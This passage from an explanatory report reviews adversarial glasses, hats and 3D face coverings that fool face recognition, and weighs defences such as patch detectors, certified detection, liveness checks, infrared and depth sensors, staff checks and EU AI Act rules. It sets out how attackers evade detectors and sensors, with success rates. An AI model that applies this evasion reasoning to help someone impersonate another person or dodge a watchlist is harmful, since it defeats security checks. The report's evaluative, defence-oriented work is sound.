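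A similar argument does work if the accessory always covers the same known region. If A and B differ only inside the frames, and so do B and C, then A and C also differ only there. Suppose a detector handles every possible pattern in that region. A slow recogniser could then try every way of filling in the region until one caused no alarm, and return the name given to that image. It would name the wearer correctly whatever was printed on the glasses, without the halving in the original proof.

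The fixed-region argument also shows that a detector can withstand every pattern on the frames only if the rest of the face is enough to tell people apart. If Anna and Boris looked identical outside the frames, filling the region one way would give a normal photograph of Anna, and filling it another way would give one of Boris. The detector would have to accept both, so Boris could pass for Anna by printing her eyes on his glasses.

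The uncovered part of the face is usually enough to identify someone. In the RADAP tests, a recogniser trained on images with holes in them still identified most people after software had blanked out the glasses. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a robust detector of adversarial glasses, but it suggests that building one is about as hard as building a recogniser that works without the covered part of the face. A developer who had such a recogniser could ignore that region.

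### Checking random pieces of the face

One defence against joint attacks is to make the detector less predictable. The detector by Xie and colleagues divides each face into nine pieces along randomly chosen lines, enlarges each piece and checks it separately. It rejects the whole photograph if it flags any piece. An attacker then has to hide the pattern in every piece without knowing where the face will be divided.

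Xie and colleagues computed hats and glasses against ArcFace, a more modern recogniser than the one in the 2019 study. They used one photograph each of 2,622 people and kept 526 for testing. They compared the random pieces with nine equal pieces and with a detector that checks the whole face. The table shows the percentage of attacks that the detectors missed, with ranges covering detectors built on different neural networks.

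| What the attacker knows | Accessory | Whole face | Equal pieces | Random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser only | Hat | 0–0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Recogniser only | Glasses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also the detector's method, but not its network | Hat | 8.7–46.6 | 0 | 0–3.8 |
| Also the detector's method, but not its network | Glasses | 3.3–18.5 | 0–0.1 | 0–0.6 |
| Everything about the detector | Hat | 100 | 95.3 | 59.1 |
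| Everything about the detector | Glasses | 99.1 | 68.6 | 36.5 |

The whole-face detector went from missing almost nothing to missing almost everything, much like the detector in the 2019 test. Using random pieces helped considerably, but an attacker with full knowledge still evaded detection with more than half of the hats and over a third of the glasses. Xie and colleagues argue that attacking many pieces at once is exponentially harder than attacking a whole image, but the detector that used equal pieces missed 95.3% of hats, which hardly supports this claim.

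Evading the detector also barely weakened the attack on the recogniser. Glasses designed only to fool ArcFace raised the average similarity to the chosen victim from 0.03 to 0.305, and glasses that also targeted the random-piece detector raised it to 0.303. Both averages are still low enough that a strict threshold would reject many of these attempts. The table counts every attack that the detector missed, whether or not the recogniser would have accepted the wearer, so it overstates how many impersonators the system would accept.

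In another respect, the table may be too favourable to the defence. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues strengthened the part of the attack that evades the detector. When the attacker knew the method but not the network, the detector missed 9.1% of glasses, up from 0.6%, and 3.1% of hats, up from 0. The full-knowledge tests used only the weakest version of the attack, so stronger versions could well push the misses above 59.1% and 36.5%.

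False alarms were rare in the main tests. The random-piece detector in the full-knowledge test accepted all 526 normal photographs, though its actual false alarm rate could still be about 0.6%. A version trained on attacks with random shapes, to prepare it for unfamiliar accessories, flagged 4.4% of normal photographs in one dataset. At that rate, 100,000 honest travellers would cause about 4,400 false alarms.

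All the attacks were digital, and the results come only from the defence's inventors. By contrast, outsiders tested the detector by Metzen and colleagues in both 2017 and 2019. An outside test of random pieces would need to include repeated attempts, because each new set of cuts gives the attacker another chance. If each attempt with glasses had an independent 36.5% chance of escaping detection, an attacker allowed three attempts would have about a 74% chance of escaping at least once. An operator who relies on randomness should therefore limit the number of attempts.

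### Keeping the detector secret

The difference between the middle and bottom rows of the table suggests that secrecy can help a great deal, but Carlini and Wagner's results are less encouraging. They trained two copies of the detector by Metzen and colleagues on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits, then attacked one copy with patterns computed on the other. The attacker knew the classifier but had no access to the detector under attack. The attack succeeded 84% of the time, and 98% when they allowed slightly larger changes.

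One likely reason for the disagreement is how similar the copies were. Carlini and Wagner's two detectors shared a design and differed only in training data, while Xie and colleagues changed the type of neural network. This would match FaceSec's finding for recognisers, and it suggests that an operator has to keep both a detector's design and its training photographs secret. The two studies also used different images and attacks, so other explanations are possible.

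Secrecy is also hard to maintain. If a company sells the same detector to many customers, attackers can obtain it from any of them, and if the detector runs on a phone, an attacker can get a copy by installing the software. Even without a copy, an attacker can learn from the system's responses. A message that an attack has been detected reveals which of the two conditions the pattern failed to meet, so a refusal without a reason reveals less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) treats such partial knowledge as a matter of degree and tests nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength. Operators who rely on secrecy need similar tests, since an attacker may know more than they expect.

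### Using several detectors

Adding more detectors gives the attacker more conditions to meet. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of honest people. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only 0.1% of attacks, but false alarms would rise to about 3% because any one detector can stop an honest person. An attacker who searches for a pattern that evades all three makes them miss together, so the combined miss rate rises above 0.1% while the higher false alarm rate stays.

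Detectors can fail together even when the attacker targets only one. *SpaNN* (2025) proposes a patch detector for systems that locate objects in pictures, and tests it against an attack designed to evade it. The same attack also evaded rival detectors. For two of them, Jedi and Themis, detection fell well below what their own papers had reported for attackers who knew about the defence. SpaNN still detected more of these attacks than its rivals did, though this result again comes from the defence's own developers.

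A third rival, ObjectSeeker, covers parts of the picture with masks whose positions don't depend on the patch. Its detection rate also fell, which *SpaNN* attributes to the attack being less effective. A stealthy patch that changes fewer answers is harder to catch with a detector that looks for changed answers. Part of the drop may therefore be harmless, so a fair comparison should count only attacks that both succeed and escape detection.

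One of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study was a chain of several stages that accepted a picture only if every stage did. Its developers had reported that the first stage caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. When Carlini and Wagner trained the detector to catch a stronger attack, the first stage caught 62% of attacks on handwritten digits and wrongly flagged 37% of normal images. The whole chain flagged 92% of normal digits and 98% of normal colour photographs. Combining several detectors is a reasonable defence only if each has a very low false alarm rate and they rely on clearly different evidence.

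### Detectors with a proof

Within its stated limits, certified detection is the only one of these defences that completely rules out joint attacks. One of the masks it applies to the photograph always covers the patch, so no pattern on a certified photograph can fool both the recogniser and the detector, however much the attacker knows about the detector.

HiCert's higher certified rate comes with more false alarms, which Tramèr's definition makes easier to see. He counts a photograph as protected only if the system accepts it without an alarm when nobody has attacked it. At the setting where HiCert certified 82.0% of ImageNet images, it gave the right answer without a false alarm for only about 42%, so at most that share would count as protected. The simpler certified detector has no such gap, so its figure remains 69.3% under Tramèr's definition.

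Attackers can also defeat a certified defence, but only by exploiting something its proof doesn't cover. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) warns against assuming that certified defences resist every adaptive attack, and cites the Shadow Attack, which was designed to break them. A wearer could get outside the proof's limits with larger frames or a second accessory, and then go back to searching for a pattern that fools both models.

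## Do liveness checks, other sensors and human staff close the gap?

An attacker can fool a recogniser and a detector together because both work from the same pixels. Operators can try to prevent this by collecting other evidence, such as whether the face is live, how it looks in infrared light, its shape, and what a member of staff sees. This evidence helps only if the accessory can't change it too.

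### What liveness checks measure

Software for presentation attack detection, often called liveness checking, may look for the edge of a photograph, the pixel grid of a screen or the unnatural surface of a silicone mask. Passive checks use only the image or video the system captures anyway, while active checks require the person to do something, such as blink or turn their head.

The international standard for testing these checks, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines a presentation attack by its goal of interfering with the system's operation, so adversarial glasses count as one. But a check that looks for paper, screens and silicone may miss them, because the wearer has a live face, moves naturally and can blink on request.

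The standard's two basic error rates are

APCER = attacks of one type that the check accepts as genuine / all attacks of that type

BPCER = genuine presentations that the check flags / all genuine presentations

The first measure, the APCER, is the share of attacks the liveness check misses, and the second is the check's false alarm rate. Neither depends on what the recogniser does. For a complete verification system, the standard's measure is the share of impostor attacks that the system accepts. Suppose Boris tries 100 times to pass for Anna in adversarial glasses. If the liveness check misses 90 attempts and the recogniser matches 30 of those to Anna, the APCER is 90% but only 30% of the attacks succeed. For a watchlist, the standard's measure is how often the system fails to return the wearer's own entry.

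Testers have to report a separate rate for each type of attack, because averages can mislead. ISO/IEC gives an example with ten types of attack. One system stops nine types every time and never stops the tenth, so it stops 90% overall. Another stops 85% of every type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type can get in every time. The second system is not safe either if it allows unlimited attempts.

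The standard also warns that error rates for one set of attacks can't be assumed to apply to another, and that a more skilled tester may find higher error rates in the same product. A vendor's good result against photographs and silicone masks is therefore weak evidence that its product will stop adversarial glasses.

### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's test of 82 liveness algorithms from 45 developers. All 82 checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion, NIST's term for dodging. They worked on stored pictures from ordinary colour cameras, about 20,000 of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. The test did not include active checks or any that use infrared or depth sensors.

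The table shows the percentage of attacks that the best and tenth-best algorithms missed when they flagged 1% of genuine pictures. The ranking differs from row to row. A dash means NIST did not test that combination.

| Attack | Impersonation, best | Impersonation, tenth | Dodging, best | Dodging, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, edges visible | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 51 |
| Photo or screen, edges out of view | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 83 |
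| Flexible silicone mask | 0 | 6 | 5 | 68 |
| Protective face mask | – | – | 0 | 51 |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7 | 47 | 13 | 55 |
| Undisclosed type 2 | – | – | 12 | 64 |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13 | 59 | 62 | 90 |
| Undisclosed type 5 | – | – | 0 | 82 |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2 | 42 | 14 | 84 |
| Undisclosed type 9 | – | – | 5 | 41 |

Products differed widely, and a good result on one attack did not predict a good result on another. When looking for dodging, one algorithm from Kakao Brain caught every type 5 attack but missed 57% of silicone masks. Results also depended on what the check was looking for. An algorithm from CyberLink missed 1.2% of type 7 attacks when it looked for impersonation and 52% when it looked for dodging, on almost the same number of pictures.

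Lowering the miss rate can cause many false alarms. To miss only 1% of type 4 attacks, the best impersonation check had to wrongly flag 20% of genuine pictures.

It is unknown whether the attacks included adversarial accessories, because NIST named only the three types that several developers detected well and withheld the other six. All nine types have public descriptions, so glasses like those from 2016 could be among them. The protective masks included patterned fabric, but NIST counted every protective mask as a dodging attack, even plain surgical ones. An algorithm that does well on this type flags people for wearing a mask, whatever is printed on it, so it would be useless to an operator who lets visitors keep their masks on.

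Video helped some algorithms. When set to miss 1% of attacks, one from Kasikorn Labs wrongly flagged 19% of genuine still pictures but only 2% of genuine videos, though that comparison included just 79 attacks. Ngan and colleagues also added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms. The combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack and most types of dodging attack. But the pictures came from an archive, so the result doesn't show how well the combination would detect a pattern designed to fool all four.

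The researchers compared false alarms by race and sex and found no obvious trend across the algorithms.

### Liveness products on the market

DHS, which ran the trials of recognition through masks, has also tested liveness checks for remote use, such as opening a bank account on a smartphone. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack in one such test. The median error rate on attacks with screens and printouts was 2%, but one system's was 88%. Results also varied with the type of smartphone, so a bank can't assume a product will work equally well for all its customers.

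DHS planned a follow-up for 2025, with limits on both missed attacks and false alarms. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of the twelve passive systems met the limit for false alarms, but only one, from Paravision, met the limit for missed attacks. It missed 1.7% of attacks, flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. Of the six active systems, three met the limit for missed attacks and two met the limit for false alarms. Idemia's met both, missing 3.3% of attacks and flagging 4.8% of genuine users, but each check took 23 seconds on average. Another active system missed no attacks but flagged about 6% of genuine users.

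The vendor Aware entered an active and a passive system. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports the company's statement that its passive system blocked every attack in class C, one of the test's three classes. Paravision's was the only passive system within the limit for missed attacks overall, so Aware's must have done worse against the other classes. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for its results on every class.

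The follow-up test focused on threats other than adversarial glasses. SC Media's *DHS ramps up fight against deepfake ID fraud* mentions deepfakes, synthetic media, masks and digital displays. By the standard's reasoning, Paravision's 1.7% figure can't be applied to a live person wearing patterned frames.

### Face coverings that pass both checks

*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) tested a much larger accessory, a 3D-printed face covering, against commercial products. The researchers photographed volunteers with a fixed camera in natural light, computed the shape and surface pattern of a covering for each of them, and attached the printed coverings to their faces. Wearers impersonated other people on two commercial recognition services, on one mobile phone and on one automated access control system.

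The researchers also sent images of the computed coverings to several commercial services that check for presentation attacks, and a high proportion passed. This evidence is weaker than the tests with wearers because the services received finished images and could not examine a live person with an infrared or depth sensor. The tests with printed coverings did include practical systems that combine recognition with a defence.

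A covering of this kind has real depth and moves with the head, so it lacks the obvious signs of a photograph. Borsukiewicz and colleagues explain that the attack searches through the settings of a 3D model of the face, which makes it more effective against systems whose internals the attacker doesn't know. A guard would probably notice something pasted over someone's face, so the threat is greatest at unattended doors and in remote checks.

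These results matter because much of the evidence on adversarial accessories comes from research models. All ten recognisers in the face-paint study by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, for example, were research models, two of them trained on synthetic faces. Even against these models, practical limits weakened the attack. When the researchers restricted the chevron patterns to a set of reference colours, a second network's accuracy rose from 58% to 83%.

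Wei and colleagues say a central challenge for designers of adversarial patches is making them transfer to unknown commercial systems without any test queries. A product may also have a strict threshold, a liveness check and a limit on attempts, which laboratory models often lack. But the 3D coverings and the phone-screen attack on commercial cameras in *From Pixels to Reality* show that a system is not secure just because it is commercial and its internals are secret.

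### Near-infrared cameras

Near-infrared light has wavelengths slightly too long for people to see. A camera with its own infrared lamps can photograph a face in complete darkness, and the room's lighting has little effect on the picture. These cameras could also disrupt an adversarial pattern, because how an ink reflects infrared light depends on its composition, not its visible colour. Two inks of different colours may appear as the same grey, so the pattern can fade or vanish.

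An attacker can avoid this problem by designing the pattern for infrared from the start. Cohen and Sharif, in *Accessorize in the Dark*, did this for six recognisers that compare an infrared picture of the visitor with ordinary photographs of enrolled people. Infrared pictures have one brightness value per pixel instead of three colour values, so glasses covering 8% of the image, or about 4,000 pixels, gave the attacker about 4,000 values to adjust instead of 12,000. The printer could also only produce brightness values from about 40 to 180 on a scale of 0 to 255. Both limits should make the attack harder, and Cohen and Sharif tested whether it still worked.

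Three people aged 28 to 31 wore the printed glasses in a dark room, with infrared lamps around the camera. For each recogniser, every wearer had one pair for dodging and another for impersonating a randomly chosen person. The researchers photographed each wearer ten times in each pair, so each success rate in the table comes from 30 pictures.

| Recogniser | People enrolled | Clean accuracy | Dodging success | Impersonation success |
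|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN | 361 | 98.3% | 93% | 100% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 361 | 99.8% | 100% | 97% |
| LightCNN-DVG-100 | 100 | 99.8% | 100% | 67% |
| LightCNN-DVG-10 | 10 | 99.9% | 100% | 77% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 361 | 99.6% | 97% | 37% |
| ResNeSt | 361 | 91.1% | 100% | 90% |

Infrared therefore gave almost no protection against dodging. The impersonation rates are less certain because they depend on only three pairings of wearer and victim. The 67% for LightCNN-DVG-100, for instance, came from two wearers who succeeded in every picture and one who always failed. The recognisers also returned the most similar enrolled person without requiring a minimum similarity. Such a threshold would probably have rejected some of the impersonators.

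LightCNN-Rob is a version of LightCNN-DVG that the researchers retrained with the rectangle method of Wu and colleagues. They tested it with glasses that people wore, whereas earlier tests of the method on faces used glasses pasted on by computer. Retraining barely affected dodging but reduced the success rate of impersonation from 97% to 37%, though one wearer still succeeded in all ten pictures.

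An attacker without access to the recogniser would succeed less often. Glasses computed to dodge LightCNN-DVG also dodged LightCNN in 63% of pictures, but never ResNeSt, which has a different design. Glasses computed to impersonate someone against one model worked against a different model in at most 37% of pictures. Cohen and Sharif expect better results from attacks built to transfer. They also caution that they tested only three wearers in a single dark room. Sunlight contains infrared, so conditions outdoors could be quite different.

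### Depth cameras

A depth camera measures how far away each point of the face is. One common type sends out pulses of light and times their return. If a pulse takes time t to travel to the face and back at the speed of light c, the distance is

d = c · t / 2

Some depth sensors time how long a pulse of light takes to reach the face and return. The round trip takes about 67 trillionths of a second longer for a point one centimetre further away. Other depth sensors project a pattern of dots and measure how the face distorts it, or compare the views from two lenses.

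Depth sensing helps detect photographs and screens because they are flat. But adversarial glasses have the same shape as ordinary ones, and the wearer's face has real depth. If a system uses depth only to check for a live face, the wearer passes the check and the recogniser still misidentifies them from the colour image.

The protection is much stronger if the system also compares the measured shape with the enrolled person's. A printed pattern doesn't change the shape of Boris's face, so in principle he would still have to resemble Anna in shape. In practice, the frames hide or distort part of the measurement, and the software that compares shapes may have its own weaknesses. A 3D-printed covering could also change the shape, so it tests such a system better than glasses do. The operator also needs a depth measurement from enrolment, which a passport photograph doesn't provide.

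### When a second sensor is independent evidence

Suppose that an operator tests a set of adversarial accessories on two sensors. A share a of them passes the first and a share b passes the second. The share that passes both must lie between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

If 40% of accessories pass the visible-light check and 20% pass the infrared check, between 0 and 20% pass both. The share is 0 if every accessory that passes the infrared check fails the visible-light one, and 20% if they all pass it, in which case the visible-light camera adds no protection. Multiplying the two rates gives 8%, which is correct only if passing one check makes an accessory neither more nor less likely to pass the other.

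These limits apply only to the accessories in the test, and an attacker who knows about both sensors can design new ones. His chance of success depends on how much control the accessory gives him over each measurement. Glasses give him some control over both the visible and the infrared image, so adding infrared creates a second condition for him to meet, but one pair might still meet both. Cohen and Sharif attacked only infrared and did not test whether one pair could fool both cameras. Glasses give him very little control over the shape of the uncovered face, so comparing that shape comes closer to providing independent evidence.

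How a system combines its sensors can undo the benefit of having more than one. A door that requires a match from both cameras forces an impersonator to fool both, but it also turns away honest users whom either camera wrongly rejects. If a match from either camera is enough, perhaps so that the door also works at night, the impersonator can choose the weaker one. An attacker can also wait for darkness if the system then relies on infrared alone.

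A watchlist again needs the opposite rule, which is to report a person if either camera finds a match. A dodger then has to fool both cameras, but the system also makes more false matches.

### What staff can add

A pattern computed against a neural network has no comparable effect on people. An officer who looks at Boris in adversarial glasses still recognises Boris, so human judgement is more independent of the recogniser than a second neural network is. Cohen and Sharif recommend having staff check that nobody wears a facial accessory. They say this is relatively expensive but that operators can introduce it immediately.

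Staff can easily notice that someone is wearing glasses, but it is much harder for them to decide whether a stranger is the person in a small photograph. Ordinary glasses, a new hairstyle or ten years of ageing can make two pictures of one person look different, and it is hard to stay attentive through a long shift in which almost every traveller is honest. Staff therefore help more by making travellers remove glasses, hats and masks and repeating the scan than by comparing faces themselves.

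The officer may also make the same errors as the machine. Someone who borrows a passport will choose one whose owner looks like him, which makes the comparison harder for both. An officer who has seen the machine report a match may look less critically, and at TSA checkpoints the officer verifies the traveller after the machine has done so. An operator could reduce this influence by having the officer decide before the screen shows the result.

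Staff help least against dodging in the street. The ISO/IEC standard notes that someone on a block-list may want the system to return no names, to avoid scrutiny by a human operator. Staff who review only reported matches never see the dodger. They could also check a random sample of unmatched people, but checking one in 1,000 would give them only a 0.1% chance of looking at any particular dodger.

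### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err, which covers adversarial glasses. The article does not set a maximum success rate for attacks or prescribe a particular defence, so its effect depends largely on the technical standards that give it detail and on how regulators apply it.

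Annex III of the Act lists remote biometric identification, such as a watchlist search with street cameras, as a high-risk use. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that someone is who they claim to be. Under this heading, the duty therefore applies to systems where the main danger is dodging and leaves out phone unlocking and many office doors, where the main danger is impersonation.

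These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems.

Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border work where it would be disproportionate. The rule protects innocent people from false matches, including those caused by an adversarial accessory, but it doesn't help find someone whose accessory prevents a match, because staff then have no match to confirm.
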